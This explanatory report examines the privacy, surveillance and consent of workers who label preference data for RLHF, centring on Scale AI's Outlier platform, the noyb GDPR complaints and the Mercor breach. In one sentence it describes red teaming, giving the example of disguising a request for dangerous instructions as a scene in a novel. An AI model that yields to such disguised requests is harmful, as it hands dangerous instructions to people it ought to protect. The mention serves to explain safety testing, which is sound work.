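# Privacy and consent of the workers whose judgments train AI models, and the effect on the honesty of their labels

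## Who are the people whose judgments train AI models, and what do they hand over?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge what those models write. A worker may pick the better of two answers to the same question, grade a single answer against a list of criteria, write an ideal answer from scratch, or try to get the chatbot to do something it should refuse. The developers use these judgments to change how the model behaves. Most workers are contractors who get their tasks through labelling platforms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI's Outlier, which recruit workers and sell their judgments to AI developers. Platforms check workers' identities, record how they work and score the results. This raises the questions of whether workers consent to such observation and whether they still report their honest opinions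 under it.

Low-paid generalists have done much of this work. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer based on reporting from 2023 and 2024, puts pay for the same type of work at $10 to $25 an hour in the US and as little as $2 for some workers in Kenya. Platforms now also compete for specialists. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), Mercor places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The bianet article *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people adding a side gig to a full-time job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees in a bad job market.

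One of the workers whose judgments train AI models is Katya, a former content marketer who lost her work to ChatGPT. The Verge and New York Magazine told her story in *You Could Be Next*, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Katya is a pseudonym because she, like most of the workers in the report, feared retaliation. She needed rent money and accepted Mercor's terms at once.

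The lower-paid end of the trade still exists. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) traced 17 firms across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. The firms' clients are mainly North American and European. The survey of 81 workers leans towards content moderation, the screening of social media posts, so it is better evidence about contracts and working conditions than about preference labelling.

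### How a choice between two answers trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that stage it tends to reproduce whatever the text contains, abuse and prejudice included. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant way of correcting this with human judgments, according to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, and in its simplest form it has four steps:

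1. The language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a worker records which is better. That record is a preference label.
2. If several workers judged the same answers, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority.
3. The developer fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The fitting raises the scores of answers that workers chose and lowers the scores of answers they rejected.
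4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In step 4, the reward model scores the answers, so no worker needs to see them. It applies the pattern in the workers' labels to questions whose answers nobody has compared.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

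P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same number to both changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Turning the formula round gives the gap that a given split of labels implies:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose 60% of workers choose answer A and 40% choose answer B. The implied gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A 75/25 split implies a gap of about 1.10, and a 90/10 split about 2.20. In practice a developer may have only one label for each pair of answers, so the reward model has to learn what the winning answers have in common across many thousands of pairs. The scores can therefore reflect a habit that many workers share, though a single odd label does little harm.

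Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the preference labels, so it depends just as much on the workers' choices.

Red teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output so that the developer can find and fix the fault. For example, a worker might disguise a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel and record whether the model complied.

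### The chain from developer to worker

Developers seldom hire these people directly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes one such arrangement. The data company Snorkel runs a project called Marlin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Freelancers with software backgrounds compare code from two models and choose the version they prefer, following Snorkel's guidelines. A task takes about an hour, and some submissions go back and forth with Snorkel's reviewers before they pass. The freelancers did not know which versions of the models they were judging.

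Many workers know less than that. Katya's managers at Mercor referred only to "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. Privacy International notes that Kenyan workers on the platform Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it, and their projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". Some workers go through outsourcing firms, which have offices and human supervisors, while platforms rely more on software to manage people. In both cases, workers deal with an intermediary that decides whether their work is acceptable, and they may not know who else will read it.

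### Where human labels still matter in 2026

Models now supply much of the feedback that people used to give. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, often by applying written principles that people chose. This is far cheaper than human feedback, and Coyne cites early studies in which it did about as well on benchmarks, or better. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check a final answer or run the code, which is cheaper still. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats these automatic checks as the stronger choice where they exist.

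Other tasks have no automatic test, such as writing a legal memo, advertising copy, or a reply to someone in distress. For these, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies two dominant forms of feedback, preference labels and rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, which a model or a person can use for grading. People often write the rubrics. On Katya's first project, several hundred workers invented questions that a user might ask, wrote ideal answers, and explained in detail what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours. On her next project, she rated conversations between a chatbot and real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

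The role of human judgment has therefore shrunk, and it has shifted towards experts, written criteria, and qualities that tests miss. A computer can check whether code runs, for example, but Project Marlin used freelancers partly to steer the model towards code that is simple and easy to maintain. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the judgment is still human. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists preference data from reinforcement learning and synthetic data from other models, but does not state who or what gave the preferences.

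### Five kinds of data about a worker

Training needs very little information from workers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training example as a prompt, two answers and a choice, with no place for a name. Everything else a worker hands over is used for hiring, payment, quality control or research on who holds which opinion. It falls into five kinds, which differ in how directly they identify a person.

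- Identity: name, documents, payment details, face and voice. Before Mercor hired her, Katya switched on her camera for an interview with an AI system that asked about her CV. The job offer then required a signed contract and a background check.
- Demographic details: age, gender, nationality, language, profession and the like. Developers want these when the labels ought to reflect a population. Coyne describes a technique called jury learning, in which the developer decides which groups of workers, in what proportions, determine the outcome. It cannot work unless the developer knows who belongs to which group.
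- Traces of behaviour: how long a task took, when the worker paused, what happened on the screen. Katya had to install monitoring software, and workers in Venezuela and Colombia have described strict timers.
- Quality scores: the platform's own figures for how good a worker is. Workers do not supply these and may never see them, yet on some platforms performance figures decide who can claim which tasks. The research group Fairwork found that none of the microwork platforms it examined told workers how it allocated work.
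- The labels and text: choices, written reasons, ideal answers, rubrics, attack prompts. A single choice between two summaries gives away almost nothing. Several thousand choices about politics, religion or medicine, all from the same person, could give away a good deal.

A worker ID, a code that stands for the worker's name, can link all five. A developer may receive only labels and codes, while the platform holds the key that matches each code to a person.

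### Honest, careless and conforming labels

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about putting all their savings into a restaurant, and a worker compares two answers. Answer A is warm and encouraging. Answer B points out that the projected income does not cover the rent.

A label is honest if it matches what the worker believes. If she compares two answers and picks B because she thinks it is better, her label is honest even if every other worker picks A or she has misread the figures. A label is careless if she pays too little attention for it to reflect any belief, such as when she picks A at the end of a long shift because it is on the left. A label is conforming if it matches what she thinks the reviewer wants instead of what she believes. For example, she may read both answers and prefer B, but pick A because B is blunt and a reviewer sent back her choice of a blunt answer last week.

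A careless label and a conforming label look identical in the data, but they affect a reward model very differently. We can use the Bradley–Terry formula to see how large the difference is.

Liu and colleagues model carelessness as a coin flip. With probability η the worker pays full attention, and the label follows the true preference p; otherwise it is heads or tails. The share of labels for A is then ηp + (1 − η)/2, which equals ½ + η(p − ½). As long as some workers pay attention, random carelessness pulls the split towards 50/50 and never past it. Their model has no term for conformity, but adding one is simple. Let a fraction c of workers, drawn evenly from both camps, choose whatever they think the reviewer favours. The share for A becomes (1 − c)p + c if they think the reviewer favours A, and (1 − c)p if they think the reviewer favours B. For a pair on which 60% of workers honestly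 prefer A, the results are:

| Labels | Share choosing A | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 60% | +0.41 |
| 20% careless | 58% | +0.32 |
| 20% conforming towards A | 68% | +0.75 |
| 20% conforming towards B | 48% | −0.08 |

Suppose 60% of workers prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. If one worker in five flips a coin instead of judging, A still wins by a smaller margin, and the developer can compensate by buying about 1.6 times as many labels to be equally confident about which answer the majority prefers. If one in five conforms by choosing B regardless of preference, B wins, and buying more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result. B wins whenever the share of workers who conform is above 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the share who prefer A. This threshold rises with the size of the majority, from one worker in six for a 60/40 split to three in eight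 for an 80/20 split.

These are illustrations, and the 20% is not an estimate of how many workers conform. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but one cannot tell from a noise rate alone how much comes from inattention and how much from conformity. Preference tasks also have no true answer to check against, since two attentive people can disagree.

Carelessness adds only noise to the labels when it is random, but real carelessness is not always random. A worker who always picks the answer on the left does little damage if the platform shuffles the positions. A worker who always picks the longer answer, to save reading, biases the reward model towards length, much as conformity biases it in one direction.

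Whether a developer should mind conformity depends on whose judgment it is paying for. Coyne contrasts two early projects. OpenAI's researchers wrote that in training InstructGPT they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they selected workers partly for agreement with themselves. Anthropic's researchers, that same year, mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Trying to predict the researchers' verdict is part of the job in the first project but distorts the data in the second. An honest label reports the worker's belief about company policy if the question is which answer fits that policy, and the worker's own view if the question is which answer is better.

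Instructions often leave unclear which of these the developer wants. OpenAI told its workers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a worker could take this as a request for the company's standard, the community's or their own. Some workers will guess what the company wants, and their labels will look like conformity even if nobody has pressured them.

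## What do labelling platforms record about workers, and where does it end up?

Outlier, Scale AI's labelling platform, is the best-documented example of what such platforms collect about workers. Its workers write prompts, correct a model's output and rank chatbot answers, so the evidence about Outlier applies directly to preference labelling. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, says in its announcement *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) that the platform has more than 900,000 freelance workers. noyb names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale AI's customers.

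Much of the evidence comes from *Surveillance at scale*, a study that the research group DiPLab and the collective Reversing.Works published on 15 October 2026. DiPLab studies the working conditions of people who train AI, and Reversing.Works analyses software in support of union action. They interviewed 35 Outlier workers in Europe and examined what data the platform's software sent to other companies. Carrer (2026) reports in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* that most of the interviewees had university degrees and lived in countries with a high cost of living. On average, the interviewees earned about €1,200 a month.

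The researchers designed the project to support legal action. Le Bonniec and Casilli's *AI Workers’ rights litigation* describes three planned steps: interviews and internal documents, then a technical search for possible breaches of EU data protection law, then a series of cases across the EU. This plan gave the researchers a reason to look hardest for evidence that supports their case. That is a bigger worry for the interviews than for the technical findings, which another engineer with access to Outlier could try to repeat. According to a ChatGPT-6 summary published by Hetzscholdt (2026) in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, the technical sample was the browser traffic of 11 workers. A sample that small can show that a practice exists, but not how many of the 900,000 workers it affects.

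On 27 October, noyb and its partners filed five complaints against Scale AI with the data protection authorities of France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, each on behalf of an individual worker. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) described the filings a day later, when no regulator had ruled on them. Scale AI rejects the allegations, but its own published documents confirm much of what it collects and are stronger evidence than the complaints.

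Outlier collects data about workers in three ways: other companies' trackers run inside the web page, a screen-monitoring tool takes screenshots on some projects, and an outside firm checks workers' faces. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against treating these as a single system.

### Trackers in the web page

noyb alleges that trackers connected to TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook and several analytics companies ran on Outlier while people worked. A tracker is another company's code that a website loads with its own page. It sends that company a record of which page the browser has opened, usually with the IP address, the type of device and an identifier that marks the same browser on later visits. Online shops, for example, use trackers to learn who looked at which product and to show those people advertisements elsewhere.

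The evidence consists of network captures, which list every request a browser sends and its destination. One Dutch worker's capture from 22 May 2026 shows connections to trackers from Fullstory, Sprig, LinkedIn, Posthog, Segment, Run.app and Google, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). A capture like this is good evidence that data left the browser, but it reveals much less about what happened next, such as how long LinkedIn kept the data or whether it used them for advertising.

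Scale AI discloses that it uses such tools. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier and its sister platform Remotasks, states that the company automatically collects internet addresses, device identifiers and the site a worker visited before. The company also shares personal information with social media and advertising networks so that it can advertise on them, and it says it does not control what those networks do with the information. The dispute is therefore about whether the trackers should run on the pages where people do paid work.

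If the web address of one of those pages contains the name of a project or a type of task, the company that receives it learns what the worker was doing and when. LinkedIn and Facebook may also be able to tell who the worker is, because many people stay logged in to their accounts in the same browser. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a data protection lawyer at noyb. Meta owns Facebook, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and is also a customer, so it could receive information about the same worker by several routes. It is not known whether Meta has ever combined that information.

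Press reports give two different numbers of trackers, sixteen and nineteen. DiPLab and Reversing.Works identified sixteen software tools in their study. Carrer describes these tools as recording biometric data and social media activity as well as behaviour on the platform, so they apparently include more than web trackers. The figure of nineteen comes from the complaints. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, says that "up to 19 trackers" follow workers while they work, so an individual worker may have encountered fewer. The Dutch capture, for example, names seven companies. The two totals could also differ because one company can run more than one tracker.

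### How a work session becomes a film

Fullstory, one of the companies in the Dutch capture, sells session replay. This is a log of page changes, clicks, typing and mouse movements from which somebody can play back a whole visit to a website. Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan (2017), in *No boundaries*, found such scripts on a growing number of ordinary websites nearly a decade ago. They typically work like this:

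1. The web page loads the script, which copies the contents of the page as the visitor sees it.
2. The script notes every keystroke, click, scroll and movement of the cursor, along with the time.
3. Every few seconds it sends a batch of these notes to the replay company.
4. The replay company's software rebuilds the page from the copy and applies the notes in order, so that a viewer sees the session unfold.

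The method needs no camera and takes no screenshots, so a worker sees no sign of it. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input and made network requests every few seconds. According to Bot Mutiny, DiPLab found that the resulting file could be used to reconstruct a video of an entire work session. The software probably sent keystrokes every few seconds. Some press accounts say it recorded them "every few seconds", but a recorder that checked the keyboard so rarely would miss most of what a person types.

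In preference labelling, a platform can therefore learn more than the worker chose to submit. Suppose the worker judging the two answers about the restaurant clicks on the blunt one and types that the encouraging one would mislead the user. She then deletes the sentence and chooses the encouraging answer instead. Her preference label contains only the second choice, but a full replay would also contain the first choice and the deleted sentence.

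The presence of a Fullstory script does not establish which text it stored or whether anyone at Scale AI has watched a replay. Companies commonly use session replay to find broken buttons and confusing pages, and a site owner can usually set the tool to leave out certain fields.

### Screen capture

Workers had already described software that took screenshots during tasks, and Eastern Eye quoted a source who said it was meant to ensure accurate payment. According to Popular AI's summary of a Scale AI screen-monitoring notice dated 19 August 2026, the company's tool captures the screen about once a minute on projects that use it, and in some circumstances records video. The images can include other browser tabs, notifications, personal content and information about other people.

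One screenshot a minute is enough to follow a task fairly closely. Carrer reports that Outlier's workers usually had about twenty minutes for each task, so a monitored task would produce around twenty screenshots, and an eight-hour day about 480. Most would show two chatbot answers, but one taken at the wrong moment could show a message from a doctor or a bank.

Scale AI deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days, with some exceptions. The company says the tool cannot record the webcam, the microphone or keystrokes that do not appear on the screen. These limits apply only to this tool, not to what Fullstory's script collects in the web page or to the video that a worker makes for a face check.

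Software also examines the captures. If it detects a suspected violation, the worker may be suspended or lose payment, and in severe cases a single capture can be enough. Workers who refuse the monitoring can stay on Outlier and do projects that do not require it, but they cannot start or continue a paid session on a project that does.

In its reply to the complaints, Scale AI stressed that workers themselves switch on the screen tool. In this respect the tool does differ from a web tracker, which starts when the page loads. A worker who has to select a window and press a button at least knows that recording has begun, and can close a private message first.

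### Face checks

Workers prove their identity by submitting an identity document and a video of their face to Persona, an American company that verifies identities for other businesses. Persona's software can turn a picture of a face into measurements and compare them with the photograph on the document. According to Bot Mutiny, the complainants object that Outlier repeated these checks without explaining why. Scale AI's policy allows checks at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter", but does not specify the length of those intervals.

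The policy allows Scale AI to use the same images and recordings to check a worker's skills. In some circumstances, workers may be able to prove their identity another way. The identity checks are meant to catch a real fraud, the sale of accounts. An undercover reporter for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* paid $70 for an Outlier account that a stranger offered on WhatsApp.

Scale AI can keep the measurements of a worker's face for up to two years after the worker last uses the platform, so somebody who trains models for three years may have face data on file for five. This is far longer than the company's limits for screen captures. If the face data leak, the worker can't replace them as they could a password.

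Carrer lists Anthropic, OpenAI and GroqCloud, a service that runs language models, among the outside companies to which Outlier's tracking software sends data. Taken at face value, this would mean that some of the developers whose models these workers train also receive files about them. But the three companies may receive the data only to process it for Persona. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, Persona publishes a list of its subprocessors, the companies it may use to handle data on its behalf, and all three appear there under "Data Extraction and Analysis". A language model could, for example, read the name and date of birth from a photograph of an identity card.

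Persona marks those three services as conditional and says not every company on the list works on every Persona product. The list shows that workers' documents could pass through an AI developer's systems, which gives regulators a reason to ask whether they did. It does not show that any particular worker's passport reached OpenAI or Anthropic, and a company that processes a document for Persona might not be free to use it for anything else.

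### What Scale AI confirms and what it denies

In a statement to Reuters on 28 October, Scale AI called the allegations in the complaints "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential project information and pay people accurately. It also denied selling workers' personal data or using the data to train its customers' AI models.

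Scale AI's statement conflicts with the complaints less than its tone suggests. The company's policy discloses the face checks, the automatic collection and the sharing with advertising networks. A company can also share data with Facebook or LinkedIn for its own advertising campaigns without selling the data. Scale AI most directly disputes the claim that it acted without workers' agreement. Whether that agreement was informed and free is both a legal and a factual question.

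The company's stated purposes fit some of the tools better than others. Screenshots can help confirm that a worker did the hours they billed, and a face check can expose somebody who has bought an account. A LinkedIn or TikTok tracker seems less likely to prevent fraud or protect a confidential project, since it sends information about the work to another company. Marketing, a reason given in Scale AI's policy, is a more natural explanation. Outlier recruits through social media, and trackers can help it find people who resemble its existing workers.

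According to the complaints, Outlier never replied to four workers who requested copies of their personal data at various times from December 2025 to May 2026. The copies would help settle the factual disputes, because they should show whether the company holds replays, how many face checks it ran and what performance records it has linked to each worker.

### What the platform and its customers do with the data

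Workers' data also affect which tasks they get. Carrer reports that an automated system assigns Outlier's tasks using records of performance and behaviour. Scale AI's policy is consistent with this, since it allows the company to study workers' activity and preferences to suggest tasks and find the most qualified people for its customers. Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at once, and whoever clicks on a task first gets it. Waiting time is unpaid. Clara, a former worker whose name Carrer changed, said she rushed from one task to the next so others would not take her work.

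Bonuses can also depend on task counts. Thomas Le Bonniec, the sociologist who studied Outlier for DiPLab, told Reuters that the platform had offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A worker who spent all 24 hours on the tasks would have just over seven minutes for each one.

Developers can train on preference labels without workers' names, but Scale AI's policy allows the company to share those names with customers, along with workers' locations, biographies, education, languages, qualifications and other information from their résumés or their activity on the platform. The stated purposes are to match workers with projects and to show customers that Scale AI has confirmed workers' identities. It is unclear from the policy how often this sharing happens, and many customers may see only codes in place of names, but workers cannot assume that the developer does not know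 their names.

Scale AI also gets data about workers from other companies. When a worker signs in with Google or Facebook, Scale AI receives their name, email address, country and age range. Vendors that run background checks and payments can add dates of birth, addresses and tax documents. If another company set up the worker's account, its administrator may have access to the information in it. If Scale AI merged with another company or sold part of its business, workers' data could go to the new owner.

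### Monitoring software on other platforms

Some companies buy monitoring software from specialist firms. Mercor has used Insightful, a program that tracks working time and can take screenshots. In July 2025, xAI told the people who train its chatbot, Grok, to install a similar product called Hubstaff, Business Insider reported at the time. Some would have had to install it on their own computers, where it could log the websites and applications they used during working hours.

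Buying such a program gives another company, and often many more, access to workers' data. Researchers from Vanderbilt University, Northeastern University and the University of California at Berkeley tested nine monitoring products, including Hubstaff and Time Doctor 2. They signed up as an employer, logged in as a worker and recorded what the software sent out (Bussewitz, 2026, *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you*). Their paper, *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), reports that all nine products sent identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies, in 121 instances. The recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the mobile advertising company AppLovin.

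Together, the nine products also sent information about online activity, such as device details and the pages a person visited, to 145 outside web domains. Each product contacted between 14 and 54 of them. Only two of the companies, Hubstaff and Time Doctor, published lists of the firms that received data, and both lists were incomplete. Identifying details leaked more often through web browsers, where most labelling takes place, than through mobile apps (104 cases against 39).

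Of the 121 instances, 76 involved the manager's account and only 45 involved the worker's. The researchers tested ordinary employer accounts and did not examine a labelling platform, which might choose different settings. The test shows that Hubstaff can send workers' details to outside companies, but not whether it did so from the computers of the people who train Grok. It is even weaker evidence about Insightful, because products varied widely in how many outside companies they contacted.

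The pattern resembles what DiPLab found at Outlier. In both cases, work software contains the kind of tracking code that advertisers put on shopping sites. A platform may install a tool to count hours without looking closely at which other companies the tool connects to.

### When the records get out

Workers' records can also leak by accident. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had kept working documents for customers including Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anybody with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Some listed workers' private email addresses, and some labelled individual workers as suspected cheats. Scale AI said it would investigate, and it stopped staff from sharing documents publicly.

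The most damaging entry was a supervisor's opinion in a spreadsheet, which took no sophisticated tracking to record and no hacking to expose. A quality score or a suspicion of cheating may rest on weak evidence, and a worker who does not know it exists cannot correct it. Once it is public under a real email address, it could follow the worker to another platform.

Mercor's loss in March 2026 was potentially much larger. The attackers reached it through LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets a company's software send requests to many language models. They added malicious code to new versions of LiteLLM, which stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. Mercor confirmed that it was one of many companies affected. The hacking group Lapsus$ then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, a database of users, video interviews and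 identity documents. That description comes from the group itself, and people who sell stolen data have a reason to exaggerate. Workers soon filed proposed class actions in the United States, alleging that Mercor had failed to protect their information.

The types of data in that claim match what Mercor asks of applicants, such as the on-camera interview that Katya gave before it hired her. If a platform stored labels and identity records separately, thieves could steal the labels without getting anyone's passport. If they obtain both, along with the key that matches worker IDs to names, they can link years of opinions to the people who gave them.

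### Do monitoring records become training data?

AI companies want models that can operate a computer, and a model can learn from examples that pair what was on the screen with what a person clicked or typed next. Session replays and screen videos of skilled people at work both contain such pairs. Workers therefore have reason to wonder whether the records a platform collects to check their hours will also be used to train a model to do their jobs.

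Scale AI says it does not train customers' models on workers' personal data. On an ordinary reading, personal data would include screen captures and activity logs that identify a worker, but not the labels, prompts and written answers, which customers pay for. The statement does not mention models that Scale AI might build for itself.

Scale AI's policy is broader than its denial. It allows the company to use information about workers' activity, including what it collects automatically, to "develop, research, and test improvements to our and our Customers' products and services". An improvement to a customer's product could be a better chatbot or just a better way of assigning tasks. The policy and the denial could both be accurate if Scale AI uses activity data to test products but not to train them. Workers have no way to check how the company uses the data.

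Scale AI has separate terms for faces and voices. Its policy does not list identity checks or recordings from skills checks among the data it may use to improve products, and the company promises not to sell or profit from either. But some customers may pay for recordings of people's voices, faces or eyes as the task itself, and Scale AI says a separate written agreement may govern those. The same worker could make one video to prove her identity and another as training data, with different rules for each.

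According to Hetzscholdt's summary, Persona, which handles the identity checks, now rules out training AI models on personal data, including biometric data. The complaints draw on an earlier version of its policy, so whether a given worker's data could be used for training may depend on when the check took place and which Persona product was used. noyb's three main grievances concern the trackers, the face checks and the unanswered requests for data. They do not include retraining on monitoring records, which remains a possibility under the policy's wording.

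## Have the workers consented, and does the law accept that consent?

A worker who joins a labelling platform often accepts its terms with a single click. That click may mean she agrees that the platform will monitor her work and check who she is, that a developer will train models on her labels, and that some tasks may expose her to harmful content. She could reasonably accept one of these terms and object to another. For example, a teacher might be glad that a chatbot learns from her judgments but not want LinkedIn to know when she was working.

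Most workers have consented in the everyday sense, since they accepted the terms and kept working. EU law sets a higher standard for consent, which much of this agreement would probably not meet. Scale AI relies on legal grounds other than consent for most of what it does with workers' data.

### What platforms tell workers

Platforms often describe their monitoring openly. Meridial tells workers that it may record their full screen during tasks and use the camera to measure their faces, track their eyes and check that they are present. An indicator appears while the screen recording is on. TELUS Digital (2026) warns its translators, raters and testers that it may read emails and review internet use on equipment it lends them, and that they should not expect privacy there. Outlier's workers switch on the screen tool themselves, but they would have to read a privacy policy to learn about the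 advertising networks.

Workers can get conflicting accounts of what happens to the information from their identity checks. An undated help page from EBIT, a separate organisation, says that workers must pass the check to work on Outlier and that Outlier does not collect the information. Scale AI's own policy allows the company to collect and store it. A worker who relied on the help page agreed to much less than the policy permits.

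The terms can also change after a worker has joined. Scale AI's 2024 policy for Outlier mentioned driving licences and other official documents, and the 2025 version added references to Persona and facial measurements. Changes take effect when the company posts them, although it promises to notify workers of important ones. Workers who joined in 2024 therefore later faced a different kind of identity check from the one they had agreed to.

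Demographic details are sometimes optional. TELUS Digital's workers can withhold their ethnicity, skin tone, eye shape and health information, or remove it later, without losing their place in the company's pool of workers. The company uses these details to find suitable projects, so a worker who withholds them may still miss out on some work.

Workers generally know that their labels will train AI, but they often don't know whose AI it is or what it will be used for. This matters to anyone who objects to a particular use. Rijo reports that in May 2026 the US Department of War's AI office raised the ceiling of its agreement with Scale AI from $100 million to $500 million. Nothing suggests that preference labels from Scale's Outlier platform go to the military, but a pacifist working on a project with a code name and an unnamed client has no way to find out whether theirs do.

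Workers can agree to a project because they were wrongly told it had no harmful content. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, a doctoral student describes being told to expect no nudity or gore on an Outlier project and then receiving pornographic audio to transcribe.

Non-disclosure agreements make all of this harder to check. Platforms have ordinary reasons for them, since details of an unreleased model are valuable to competitors. But a worker who is not allowed to discuss a task outside the project cannot easily learn whether its demands are normal. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, concludes that these agreements routinely prevent workers from reporting harms or seeking redress. It adds that many workers have no written terms. The report draws on earlier studies and on consultations in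 Africa and Asia, and covers content moderators as well as people who label data. It is evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common these agreements are in preference labelling.

In the EU, a non-disclosure agreement does not remove a worker's right to complain to a data protection authority. Five Outlier workers have used that right, and noyb blacked out their names in the published complaints.

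### How one developer reported consent

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of more than 40,000 preference comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA commissioned. Over 6,400 workers from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited those who judged general, scientific and programming questions, and the language company Translated recruited those who judged answers in languages other than English. Three to five workers compared each pair of answers, and each explained their choice in a sentence or two.

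Wang and colleagues report that the vendors obtained every worker's consent to use the data for model training and completed an ethical review before collection began. The researchers filtered out unsafe prompts and answers in advance and told workers to flag and skip any that remained. Translated writes its contracts in clear language and does not ask workers to give up their right to go to court. Scale AI has a hotline where workers can report concerns anonymously.

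This account deals with two of the four kinds of consent: consent to the use of labels in training, and consent to exposure to harmful content, where most of the risk was removed. Wang and colleagues do not report whether workers agreed to monitoring or identity checks, what information the consent form contained, or whether those who refused could get other work. NVIDIA also published the dataset under a licence that lets anyone download and reuse it, including commercially, and workers who agree to let a company train on their labels have not necessarily agreed to that.

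Scale AI and Translated managed the workers, so NVIDIA's researchers had to rely on these vendors' word that the workers had consented. The ethical review also relied on the vendors, which had a financial interest in the project going ahead because they were selling the labels.

### When labelling counts as research on people

In American universities, researchers who study people normally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that examines the risks and the consent form. The federal regulation behind this system, the Common Rule, applies when a researcher obtains information *about* a living person, for example by interacting with them, and analyses it. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that most cases in machine learning depend on the word "about".

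If a researcher uses the worker's choice between the two answers about the restaurant only to train a reward model, the choice is information about the answers, and the worker is simply doing a job. She becomes a research subject if the researcher uses the same choice to study whether older workers prefer blunter advice, because it is then information about her.

A project can cross this line after the labels have been collected. Wang and colleagues noticed that Scale AI's workers tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often called it slightly better. They suggested that Scale AI might train its workers, deliberately or otherwise, to give stronger judgments, though easier questions could also explain the difference. The hypothesis is mild, covers thousands of people at once and harmed nobody, but it is still about the workers, and it came from data they supplied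 to train models.

Kaushik, Lipton and London also describe a loophole. If one team collects labels without doing research on the workers and publishes the data without names, a second team can use the data to study how the workers behave, and neither project needs review. This is because the first team analysed nothing about the workers, and the second never met them or received anything that identifies them. A single team that did both would have needed review.

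*Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) argues that the legal category of human-subjects research is a poor guide to risk, because a disturbing text can upset a worker just as much when the researcher is interested only in the text. It also argues that the federal rules did not anticipate online crowdsourcing, so researchers should weigh the possible harm to workers even when a review board would not classify the project as human-subjects research.

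This debate mostly doesn't apply to commercial labelling. The Common Rule covers research funded by the US government, though some institutions choose to apply it more widely. An AI developer that buys preference labels with its own money has no general duty to submit the project to a review board. That leaves review to the companies involved, as with HelpSteer3.

### What EU law counts as consent

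The strictest general rules come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to companies outside Europe if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Scale AI named a GDPR representative in Dublin in its 2024 policy. A company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. Consent is only one possible basis, as Korff explains in a submission on AI and data protection. Others include a contract that cannot be carried out without the data and a legal obligation, such as keeping tax records.

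Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It is not free if a person would suffer for refusing or withdrawing it, and the regulation treats it as doubtful wherever one side has much more power than the other. European regulators have long held that employees can rarely give valid consent to their employer, because they may fear the consequences of refusing.

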